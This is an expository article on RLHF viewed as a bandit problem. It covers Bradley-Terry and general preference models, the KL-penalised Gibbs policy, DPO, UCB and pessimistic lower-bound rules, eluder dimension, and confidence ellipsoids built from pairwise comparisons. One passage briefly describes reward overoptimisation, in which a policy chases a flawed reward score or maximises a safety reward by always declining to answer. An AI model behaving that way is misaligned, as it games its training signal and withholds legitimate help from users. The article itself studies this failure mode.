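# Optimism and Pessimism in Preference Learning for Language Models

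## Learning from comparisons as a bandit problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on thousands of choices that people make between its answers. People can usually tell which of two answers is better, even if they could never write down a formula for a good one. But their choices cover only a small fraction of what a model could write, so estimates of quality based on them are uncertain, and for some answers very uncertain. Bandit theory, the study of repeated choice among options of unknown value, has two standard rules for acting on uncertain estimates. Under optimism, the learner treats a poorly measured option as better than its estimate and therefore tries it, while under pessimism it treats the option as worse and avoids relying on it. Researchers have applied both rules to language models, though Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling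 Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, argue that a standard ingredient of RLHF, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, can make both unnecessary.

### From choices to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic RLHF procedure into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions, usually one trained to imitate written demonstrations. They then collect human comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples responses from the language model, scores them with the reward model and shifts the language model towards responses that score well. RLHF is now one part of a longer post-training process, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check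 the answer. Lambert says RLHF is mainly useful for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3, is the usual example of learning from comparisons. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations and then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so about 33,000 prompts yielded many more comparisons. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

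Two details of that project bear on uncertainty. The labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues considered this high for so complex a task, but at that rate a single comparison is still a noisy measurement. Most of the comparisons came from the supervised model, and only some from models already trained with reinforcement learning, so the labellers mostly judged text that the starting model was already likely to produce.

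### Prompts as contexts, responses as arms

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of a gambler facing a row of slot machines, the "arms", whose payouts are unknown. Each pull gives information only about the pulled arm. In a contextual bandit, the gambler receives some information before each pull that affects which arm is best. For language models, the prompt is the context, each possible response is an arm, and the model is the policy, a rule that gives each response a probability for a given prompt. Ouyang and colleagues called their reinforcement learning stage "a bandit environment" because it presents a prompt, takes a response, returns a reward and ends. When the feedback is a comparison, the learner pulls two arms and finds out only which one won, a setting that theorists call a dueling bandit.

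This bandit problem has far more arms than a casino does. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one at a time), there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. A learner cannot try them all, so it must generalise from the responses it has seen to those it has not. Theorists make this tractable by restricting the reward to some class of functions. For instance, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response.

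Treating a language model as a contextual bandit discards some structure. The model writes token by token, which is naturally described as a Markov decision process, where each action changes the state from which the next one starts. A contextual bandit is the special case with one step, and the survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopts it for RLHF explicitly for simplicity. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes a resulting mismatch in common practice, in which the reward model scores the finished response, as in a bandit, while PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, optimises token by token. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) replaces the sentence-level reward with token-level rewards, and *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) proves its results for a class of multi-step processes that includes token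 generation. The bandit view gives no way to credit a good answer to particular words within it, but this matters little for studying uncertainty as long as people judge whole responses. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a policy over tokens is also a policy over responses.

Dialogue is a more serious omission. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) give the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well. Asking the user for details may be better, but a rater who sees only that turn can hardly tell, because the question's value depends on the user's reply and the answer that follows. Lang and colleagues therefore compared entire conversations, and their multi-turn algorithms outperformed single-turn ones in a simulated teaching task. Results about bandits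 do not necessarily apply to multi-turn dialogue.

### Two models of how people choose

To learn from comparisons, one needs an assumption about how they arise. The most common is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden reward r(x, y) and sets

P(y₁ beats y₂ given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards have an even chance of being chosen; a gap of 0.5 gives the better response a 62% chance, and a gap of 1 gives it 73%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the function r that makes the observed choices most likely, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over the data. Because the formula uses only differences in reward, adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the probability of any choice. Comparisons therefore cannot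 determine the absolute level of reward.

A hidden reward also forces preferences to be transitive, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. Real feedback can contain cycles, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, and averaging over people can create them even when each individual is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three groups of nearly equal size judge three responses. One group always prefers the second response to the first, another the first to the third, and the remaining group the third to the second. Every group is evenly split on all other pairs. Across the whole population, each response beats one rival about two thirds of the time and loses to the other about as often, a pattern that no set of scores can reproduce. A Bradley-Terry reward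 model would still produce scores. If one group were slightly smaller than the others, the model would score one response slightly higher, and a pure reward maximiser would choose it every time.

The general preference model has no hidden reward. It gives only a win probability for each pair of responses, and the two responses' chances must sum to one. Without rewards there is no highest-scoring response, so Munos and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In their example, this is a nearly even mixture of the three responses. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of the general model, and theorists still study both, as in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026).

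### The KL penalty and the Gibbs policy

A learner that simply maximised the fitted reward would run into trouble. Xiong and colleagues point out that the policy with the highest "safety reward" may be one that always declines to answer, and an imperfect reward model invites reward overoptimisation, a fall in true quality as the policy chases a flawed score. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before preference training:

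J(π) = expected reward under π − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves probability onto responses that the reference rarely produces. A larger η lets the policy move farther from the reference. Many papers write the coefficient 1/η as β.

This objective has an exact solution, the Gibbs policy:

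π_r(y given x) = π_ref(y given x) × exp(η r(x, y)) / Z(x).

The solution multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Every response that the reference could produce keeps some probability, so the solution is random. Wu and colleagues note that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of e^η. Under the general preference model, the equilibrium policy has the same form, but with the reward replaced by the probability of beating the equilibrium policy.

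A small example makes the effect of η concrete. Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Gibbs policy, η = 1 | Gibbs policy, η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.5 | 88.6% | 34.2% |
| B | 0.09 | 0.6 | 9.8% | 9.3% |
| C | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.6% | 56.5% |

C is by far the best response, but the reference model almost never writes it. At η = 1, the best policy under the penalty gives C a probability of only about 1.6%, and expected reward rises only from 0.514 under the reference model to 0.518. At η = 10, C's probability is about 56% and expected reward reaches 0.79. Knowing C's reward accurately therefore helps very little when regularisation is strong, but a great deal when it is weak.

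### Fitting the policy directly

Taking logarithms of the Gibbs formula and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = (1/η) log(π_r/π_ref) + (1/η) log Z(x), so a policy determines the reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt. In the table, the policy at η = 10 gives C about 56 times its reference probability and A about 0.38 times. The logarithms of those ratios differ by 5, and dividing by η = 10 gives 0.5, the difference between the two rewards.

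Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this to remove the separate reward model. They substituted the implied reward into the Bradley-Terry likelihood, where the awkward Z(x) term cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

−log σ( (1/η) log[π(winner)/π_ref(winner)] − (1/η) log[π(loser)/π_ref(loser)] ).

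Training on this loss, known as direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of winners relative to losers and gives most weight to pairs that the implied reward currently ranks wrongly. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue. DPO is simpler to run, but it uses the same comparisons and Bradley-Terry assumption, so it provides no extra information about responses missing from the data.

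### Who chooses the comparisons

In offline learning, the data set is complete before training starts, as in the original form of DPO. In online learning, the learner influences what people compare. Li, Oh and Li (2025) describe the usual loop in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*. The learner fits a reward model to the comparisons so far, updates the policy against it, samples new pairs of responses from the updated policy, has people label them, adds the labels to the data and repeats. Xiong and colleagues also study a hybrid, in which an online learner starts with an existing data set.

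Theorists score the two settings differently. For an online learner the usual measure is regret, the sum over rounds of the gap between the best policy's value and the value of the policy used:

Regret(T) = Σ over rounds t = 1 to T of [J(π_r) − J(π_t)], where r is the true reward.

At η = 10, the best policy in the example has a value of 0.597 after the KL penalty, compared with 0.514 for the reference policy. A learner that always used the reference policy would add 0.083 to its regret each round, or 83 over a thousand rounds. With a good algorithm, total regret grows more and more slowly. For an offline learner, a more natural measure is sample complexity, the number of comparisons needed to find a policy whose value is within ε of the best.

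The number of comparisons this takes depends on coverage, which is how well the data represent the responses a given policy would produce. A common measure is the ratio of a response's probability under that policy to its probability in the data. If the data come from the reference policy, the ratio for C is 1.6 for the Gibbs policy at η = 1 and about 56 for the one at η = 10. Xiong and colleagues call good coverage of every response extremely hard to achieve for language because the space of responses is exponentially large. A weaker condition, single-policy coverage, requires only that the data represent what the best policy would write. Comparisons don't reveal the absolute level of reward, so *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) adapts the condition to allow for this.

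When coverage is poor, even a large data set can contain little evidence about some responses. If we draw 1,000 pairs from the reference policy in the example, about 810 compare A with itself and only about 18 compare A with C. C should win 62% of those 18, but about one time in five it will win nine or fewer by chance. The learner will then see no sign that C is better.

The consequences depend on whether the learner underestimates or overestimates a response. Suppose the learner estimates C's reward as 0.5 when it is really 1.0. Even at η = 10, the Gibbs policy for that estimate gives C a probability below 1%, so an online learner that samples from it seldom collects the comparisons that would correct the mistake. Li and colleagues warn that if the best response has a low probability, sampling that relies on the policy's own randomness may never find it. Now suppose C's reward is really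 0.5 and the learner estimates it as 1.0. The policy then gives C a probability of 56%, and the policy's true value after the KL penalty is 0.31, well below the reference model's 0.51. An offline learner cannot gather the evidence that would expose the error.

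## Confidence bounds when rewards are numbers

A learner that underestimates a response rarely tries it, and a learner that overestimates one relies on it too much. Bandit theorists developed remedies for both mistakes in a simpler setting, where each pull of an arm returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of the winner of a comparison. This setting has no reference policy or KL penalty. The goal is to pull the arm with the highest mean reward, and regret is the reward the learner loses by pulling other arms.

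### Two rules for the same pair of arms

Both rules need a measure of how far an average may lie from the truth. Suppose a learner draws n independent rewards from an arm. Hoeffding's inequality, which Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, take as their starting point, guarantees that with probability at least 1 − δ the average lies within

w = √( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

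of the arm's true mean. This w is the confidence width. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

Suppose the learner has pulled a familiar arm 1,000 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and a new arm once, with a reward of 1. The bounds at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) are as follows.

| Arm | Samples | Average | Width | Lower bound | Upper bound |
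|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.043 | 0.557 | 0.643 |
| New | 1 | 1.0 | 1.36 | −0.36 | 2.36 |

Mean rewards must lie between 0 and 1, so the new arm's confidence interval includes every possible value. An optimistic learner pulls the new arm because it has the highest upper bound, while a pessimistic learner stays with the familiar arm because it has the highest lower bound.

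The sensible choice depends on whether the learner can keep pulling arms. If it can, trying the new arm once sacrifices little reward, and the learner can use what it finds out for the rest of the run. If it must settle on one arm now, choosing the new arm is risky, because the evidence for it is a single draw. An arm that gives a reward of 1 only a tenth of the time would still produce that draw one time in ten.

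### How a greedy learner gets stuck

A greedy learner ignores the widths of the confidence intervals and pulls the arm with the highest average reward. In the table, it would try the new arm, just as an optimistic learner would. The two can choose differently when a good arm's first few rewards are low.

Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while another always gives 0.4. A greedy learner pulls each arm once, then always pulls the one with the higher average so far. With probability 0.4, the better arm gives 0 on its first pull. The learner then switches to the other arm and never returns, because that arm's average stays at 0.4. It loses an average of 0.2 in every later round, so the expected regret is at least 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 per round, or about 80,000 over a million rounds. More time doesn't help, because the learner collects no further data on the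 arm it has misjudged.

The usual fix is to pull a random arm with some small probability ε. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) point out in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* that regret still grows in proportion to time if ε is constant. With two arms and ε = 0.1, a learner that has already identified the better arm still pulls the worse one in 5% of rounds. Decreasing ε in proportion to 1/t avoids this, but the learner must know in advance a lower bound on the gap in expected reward between the best arm and the next best to set the schedule.

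### Upper confidence bounds

Auer and colleagues' rule, UCB1, needs no such knowledge. The learner pulls every arm once, and from then on it pulls the arm with the highest value of

average reward + √( 2 log t / n ),

where t counts all pulls so far and n counts the pulls of that arm. The second term is the exploration bonus. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality with a failure probability that shrinks as t⁻⁴, so the bounds become more cautious as the run goes on. The bonus of a neglected arm keeps rising slowly, and sooner or later the learner must go back to it.

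In the example where the greedy learner got stuck, this happens almost at once. After the better arm's unlucky first pull, both arms have the same bonus, so the learner pulls the 0.4 arm again. That arm's upper bound is now 0.4 + 1.05 = 1.45. The better arm's is slightly higher, at 0 + 1.48 = 1.48, so the learner pulls it on the fourth turn.

The proof that this works is short, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) sets it out clearly. Suppose that every arm's true mean lies within its width w of its average. Then, in any round,

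best arm's mean ≤ best arm's upper bound ≤ pulled arm's upper bound ≤ pulled arm's mean + 2w.

The first step holds because upper bounds lie above true means, and the second because the learner pulled the arm with the highest upper bound. The third holds because the pulled arm's average exceeds its mean by at most w, and the bonus adds another w. The regret of a round is therefore at most twice the pulled arm's width. If the arm was a poor choice, its width must have been large, and pulling it reduces that width.

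Adding up the widths bounds the total regret. Over T rounds, a width is at most √(2 log T / n), and the sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is at most 2√N. An arm with N pulls therefore contributes at most 4√(2 log T) × √N, apart from its first pull. When K arms share T rounds, the sum of their √N terms is at most √(KT), which it reaches when all arms get equal shares. Total regret is therefore at most about 4√(2KT log T). Ignoring the logarithm, this grows like √T, so four times as many rounds bring only about twice the regret. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) shows that most rules of this kind have a width proportional to 1/√n and that one argument covers them all.

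When the gaps between arms are large, the same inequality gives a better bound. An arm whose mean lies Δ below the best can be pulled only while 2w is at least Δ, so it is pulled at most about 8 log T / Δ² times. Auer and colleagues prove that expected regret is at most the sum of 8 log T / Δ over the inferior arms, plus a small constant. For the two arms above, with Δ = 0.2, this bound is about 550 after a million rounds, while the greedy learner's expected regret is at least 80,000. After 1,000 rounds, though, the bound is 277, which is more than the 200 a learner would lose by pulling the wrong arm every time.

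*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea of the upper bound to Lai and Robbins, who showed in 1985 that logarithmic growth in regret is the best possible for fixed arms. The √T rate is the worst case over all possible gaps between arms. A gap of about 1/√T is too small for the learner to detect within T rounds, so a regret of about 1/√T per round adds up to about √T. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), UCB is optimal in this worst-case sense up to logarithmic factors.

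The bonus used to prove UCB1's regret bound is larger than it needs to be in practice. Auer and colleagues simulated seven problems with two or ten arms for 100,000 pulls each. A variant with a bonus based on each arm's observed variance did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all of them, although they could not prove a regret bound for it. Random exploration with a decreasing ε usually did best when they tuned it to the problem, but its performance deteriorated quickly without that tuning.

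### When arms share features

UCB1 has to pull every arm at least once, which is impractical when the arms are all possible responses to a prompt. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) studies arms described by d known features, where the mean reward is a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights θ*. Each pull then provides information about every arm that shares those features.

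The learner proceeds in three steps. It first fits the weights to past rewards by regularised least squares, which gives an estimate θ̂. It then records which directions the data cover in a matrix V = λI + Σ xxᵀ, where x is the feature vector of each arm it has pulled and λ is the strength of the regularisation. Lastly, it forms a confidence set, an ellipsoid around θ̂ that contains every θ with

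√( (θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂) ) ≤ c, where c = R √( 2 log( det(V)^½ / (δ det(λI)^½) ) ) + S√λ.

R measures the noise in the rewards and S is an upper limit on the length of θ*. With probability at least 1 − δ the true weights lie in the ellipsoid in every round. The learner pulls the arm that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set, which amounts to choosing the highest value of

xᵀθ̂ + c √( xᵀV⁻¹x ).

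The more past pulls have covered the direction x, the smaller the square root. Suppose there are two features, λ is 1, and the learner has pulled an arm with features (1, 0) 1,000 times and one with features (0, 1) once. The root is 0.03 for the first arm and 0.71 for the second. For an arm with features (0.5, 0.5), which the learner has never pulled, the root is 0.35, nearly all from the second feature. If each arm has a feature of its own, the root reduces to 1/√(n + λ), close to the 1/√n of ordinary UCB.

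The earlier proof carries over, with each round's regret at most twice c times the root. The roots add up to about √(dT) and c grows like √d, so regret is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, however many arms there are. Most of the technical work is in setting c, because the learner's choices depend on the rewards it has already seen. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that several earlier papers went wrong by overlooking this dependence. Their proof also gave smaller ellipsoids than previous correct proofs, and regret fell by an order of magnitude in simulations. An unnecessarily large ellipsoid increases regret because it leads the learner to explore arms it could already have ruled out.

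### How long an unknown reward can keep surprising

Few reward functions are linear in features known beforehand. *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) extends the argument to any class of reward functions. The learner keeps every function in the class that fits the data well and pulls the arm with the highest reward predicted by any of them. Regret is again at most the sum of the widths, where an arm's width is now the largest difference between the remaining functions' predictions for it. How fast these widths shrink depends on how much each pull reveals about the other arms.

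Russo and Van Roy explain the eluder dimension with a politician who wants to hide her position from reporters but must tell them something new each time. The dimension is the largest number of statements she can make before her position follows from what she has said. Formally, two functions in the class are ε-close on a set of arms if the square root of their summed squared differences on those arms is at most ε. An arm is ε-predictable from earlier arms if any two functions that are ε-close on the earlier arms also differ by at most ε on this one. The eluder dimension at tolerance ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, no arm is ε′-predictable from its predecessors.

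Suppose that exactly one of four arms has reward 1, the others have reward 0, and there is no noise. A learner who tries the arms in turn can be surprised by each of the first three pulls, as long as the earlier ones returned 0. After three zeros, the fourth arm must have reward 1, so the dimension is three. With n arms, Russo and Van Roy's definition gives n − 1, although they state n. If rewards are instead a weighted sum of two features, two noiseless pulls in different directions determine both weights and therefore every other reward. With a tolerance ε, the dimension of linear functions is at most of order d log(1/ε), as *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) records.

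In the one-winner class, a model can also have good average accuracy without helping a learner find the best arm. With 1,000 arms, a model that predicts 0 for every arm is correct on 999 of them, but the learner still needs about 500 pulls on average to find the winner.

Russo and Van Roy's regret bound is of order √(eluder dimension × log covering number × T). The covering number is the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class, and its logarithm measures how easily the learner can overfit. For linear rewards, both factors are of order d up to logarithms, so the bound matches the d√T rate. But if any one response could be uniquely good, as in the four-arm example, the eluder dimension would be nearly as large as the number of possible responses, and the bound would be too large to be useful.

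The most optimistic function in a large class can also be very hard to compute. Thompson sampling avoids that search by drawing one reward function at random, according to its probability given the data, and pulling the best arm under that function. The same bounds hold for Thompson sampling on average over the prior, and *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) derives a rate of d√T log T for linear rewards.

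### Lower confidence bounds for fixed data

When the data are fixed, overestimating a reward is more dangerous than underestimating it. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, give an example in which the best arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Most of the data come from the best arm. If there are 20 inferior arms with one sample each, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one of them gave a 1, and a greedy learner will choose such an arm over the best one. More data does not fix this if the number of rarely sampled arms can grow with it. For every sample size from 500 upwards, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a problem in which about 91% of the samples come from the best arm and the greedy choice still falls short of that arm's reward by nearly 0.3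 on average.

Each arm's average observed reward is correct in expectation, but the learner uses the same data to estimate the arms and to choose among them. It therefore tends to choose an arm whose reward it has greatly overestimated. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this spurious correlation. Arms with few samples tend to have the largest errors, so they are the most likely to be chosen because of an overestimate.

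The remedy is to use the exploration bonus with its sign reversed. In Rashidinejad and colleagues' version, the learner chooses the arm with the highest value of

average reward − √( log(2K/δ) / (2n) ),

and gives any arm without data an average of 0 and a penalty of 1. The K inside the logarithm makes the bounds hold for all arms at once. If they do,

chosen arm's mean ≥ chosen arm's lower bound ≥ best arm's lower bound ≥ best arm's mean − 2w,

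where w is now the width of the best arm. The loss is at most twice that width, no matter how little the data reveal about the other arms. A badly measured arm can win only if its lower bound is the highest, and then its true mean is at least that high.

The same steps for a greedy learner give a loss of at most the best arm's width plus the chosen arm's width. Pessimism removes the second term. The penalty is unnecessary if every arm has the same number of samples, because all the widths are then equal and adding or subtracting them doesn't change the ranking. Some later results in favour of greedy rules rely on other ways of keeping both terms small.

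The proof works for a comparison with any arm, so the learner does nearly as well as any well-covered arm. This guarantee is useful when the data barely cover the best arm. Jin and colleagues extend the result to decisions with several steps, where the loss is at most twice the total uncertainty along the path the best policy would take. With linear features, their penalty has the same form as the optimistic bonus, a constant times √(xᵀV⁻¹x). They also prove that no method can eliminate the uncertainty along the best policy's path, because the data lack the necessary information.

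Pessimism is not always the best way to use fixed data. Let C be one divided by the best arm's share of the data, so that C = 100 if it supplies 1% of the samples. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the lower-bound rule loses at most about √(C/N) with N samples, and that no rule can do much better when C is 2 or more. If the best arm supplies more than half of the data, choosing the most frequent arm is far better. With a share of two thirds, this imitation rule has an expected loss below 0.003 after 100 samples. The lower-bound rule would become the imitation rule with a very large penalty and a greedy rule with no penalty, but no single penalty is optimal both for C below 2 and for C of 2 or more. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that with two or more contexts, the lower-bound rule is optimal up to logarithmic factors for every C. Its loss in that setting falls like 1/N instead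 of 1/√N when the data is close to an expert's choices.

### The classical rates

An online learner's regret thus grows like √T, and an offline learner's loss falls like 1/√N. Both rates imply that finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. In the online case, a policy picked at random from the T that the learner used loses 1/√T on average, so getting this loss down to ε takes 1/ε² rounds.

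*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) finds that in nearly all the results it surveys, the number of samples is roughly 1/ε² times a coverage factor and a factor for the complexity of the problem. Coverage can easily be the largest of the three. Measuring one arm to within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 samples by Hoeffding's inequality, and measuring it to within 0.01 takes about 18,400. If only 1% of the data concern that arm, the totals rise to about 74,000 and 1.8 million.

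## Confidence bounds built from comparisons

With numeric rewards, every confidence width starts from an average. When a person prefers response A to response B, the learner gets evidence that A's reward is higher but no number to average. The learner can still build an ellipsoid and a width from many such choices, but the width measures uncertainty about the difference in reward between two responses. Its size also depends on how one-sided the choices are.

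### What the choices leave open

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward, so comparisons cannot reveal an amount b(x) added to the rewards of all responses to a prompt x. This shift does not affect the final policy, because it multiplies each numerator and Z(x) in the Gibbs formula by the same factor, e^(ηb(x)), which cancels. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, note that such shifts also leave the optimal policy unchanged under a broad family of alternatives to the KL penalty.

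Confidence bounds are more sensitive because uncertainty about the reward of a single response includes uncertainty about b(x), which comparisons cannot reduce. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) fixes the level of the rewards by requiring the reward weights to sum to zero. If each response has its own weight, this sets the average reward to zero, and the data can then determine every reward as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the responses.

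### The ellipsoid for feature differences

Suppose that each response y to a prompt x has d known features φ(x, y), and that its reward is θ*ᵀφ(x, y) for unknown weights θ*. Comparison i enters the calculation through the difference

zᵢ = φ(xᵢ, first response) − φ(xᵢ, second response)

and a label oᵢ, which is 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. The learner begins with the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂, which minimises the same loss as a Bradley-Terry reward model, known as the log-loss. This takes the place of least squares. Saha (2021), in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits*, finds θ̂ by solving Σ (oᵢ − σ(θ̂ᵀzᵢ)) zᵢ = 0, which means that predicted and observed wins balance in every feature. If one response has won all its comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising as its estimated lead grows, so Zhu and colleagues also limit the length of θ to some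 B.

Next, the learner records which differences the data cover, in the matrix

V = λI + Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed data set and with probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights satisfy

√( (θ* − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ* − θ̂) ) ≤ c, where c = C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / γ² + λB² ).

Here C is a universal constant and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the reward gaps the model allows. (Zhu and colleagues divide the sum in V by the number of comparisons; the version above is rescaled to match the one for numeric rewards.) Saha studies a learner that chooses the pairs as it goes, starting with a period of random comparisons that covers every direction. The resulting ellipsoid has the same shape, with an extra logarithm.

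The width of a pair follows directly. For two responses with feature difference z, the estimated reward gap lies within

c √( zᵀV⁻¹z )

of the true gap. Compared with linear bandits, the formula has a feature difference in place of a feature vector, and c contains the factor 1/γ.

For example, a learner might have 100 comparisons of response A with response B and none with a third response, C. Each response has its own feature, and λ is 1. The rows of V are then (101, −100, 0), (−100, 101, 0) and (0, 0, 1). For A against B, z is (1, −1, 0) and zᵀV⁻¹z = 2/201, so the width before scaling by c is about 0.10. For A against C, z is (1, 0, −1) and zᵀV⁻¹z = 101/201 + 1, so the width is 1.23.

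Comparisons also inform the learner about pairs that nobody has compared directly. If people now compare A with C ten times, the width for that pair falls from 1.23 to 0.31. The width for B against C falls almost as far, to 0.32, because the learner can estimate the difference between B and C from their comparisons with A.

V does not depend on the labels, so a hundred comparisons of A and B narrow the width for that pair by the same amount whether A won 50 of them or 99. This keeps the matrix simple, but the two results provide different amounts of information about the gap between A and B, and the proof uses γ to account for the worst case.

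Rankings can be used in the same way, with a ranking of K responses adding the feature differences of all K(K − 1)/2 pairs to the matrix. InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into pairs and fitted the pairs separately. Zhu and colleagues prove that this estimate converges, although using the likelihood of the whole ranking gives a more precise estimate in large samples.

### Choosing a baseline

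An optimistic or pessimistic learner often needs one bonus or penalty per response. It can choose a baseline response and use the width of the confidence interval for the reward gap between each response and that baseline. The choice of baseline greatly affects the bonus or penalty in the example with 100 comparisons of A and B.

| Baseline | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
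| B | 0.10 | 0 | 1.23 |
| C | 1.23 | 1.23 | 0 |
| Average over a policy choosing A 90%, B 9%, C 1% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.21 |

Without a baseline, the widths of A and B stay at about 0.71 however often people compare the two, because the common level of their rewards remains unknown. Using C as the baseline is even worse, because it gives the familiar responses A and B large widths and the unfamiliar C a width of zero. A pessimistic learner would then penalise A and B for the lack of data on C.

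Zhu and colleagues subtract a reference vector v from all features in their pessimistic version of maximum likelihood. Their guarantee holds for any v, but it is weak if the data contain little information about the gap between the best policy and v. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. Wu, Shi and colleagues instead average the pairwise bonus over responses from the current policy. The last row of the table shows this average if the policy used there is the current one. This average needs no single baseline response, and it stays small for a familiar response as long as the data connect that response to most of those the policy produces.

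### From search engines to whole trajectories

Learning from comparisons is older than language models. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, wanted search engines to learn from users while running. User behaviour doesn't give a reliable score for a set of results, but it shows which of two alternatives people prefer. Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, studied the version with a finite set of arms.

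The learner needs a measure of regret that covers two arms. Average regret is the mean of the two arms' shortfalls from the best arm, while weak regret is the shortfall of the better one. If A, B and C have rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, comparing C with A has an average regret of 0.25 and a weak regret of zero. Comparing C with itself has zero regret by both measures but yields no information.

A dueling algorithm must end up comparing good arms with each other, even though the first arm then wins only about half the time. Saha explains why an ordinary bandit algorithm fails to do this when it treats each pair as one arm, with the first response's chance of winning as its reward. The pair with the highest chance of a win consists of the best arm and the worst, so the algorithm settles on C against A and loses 0.25 in every round.

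Early dueling algorithms kept a table of win rates for all pairs, which is impractical with many arms. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024), Dudík and colleagues added context to the problem in 2015. Saha points out that their regret bound grows in proportion to the number of arms, so it becomes meaningless for very large sets. Saha's algorithms use feature differences and the ellipsoid above. One has regret of order d√T, and the other improves this to √(dT), up to logarithmic factors and the inverse slope.

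In *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022) extended the approach from the logistic curve to other known curves, such as the normal distribution function of the Thurstone-Mosteller model. They also proved that weak regret has a lower bound of the same order as average regret, so including just one good arm in each pair is no easier in the worst case. In *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021) gave an algorithm for preferences without linear rewards that works with a general class of functions for the win probabilities.

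In multi-step reinforcement learning, a person compares two trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions. The ellipsoid still applies if zᵢ is the difference between the two trajectories' summed features. Zhu and colleagues credit Pacchiano, Saha and Lee's *Dueling RL* (2021) with extending earlier results from small tables of states to linear rewards.

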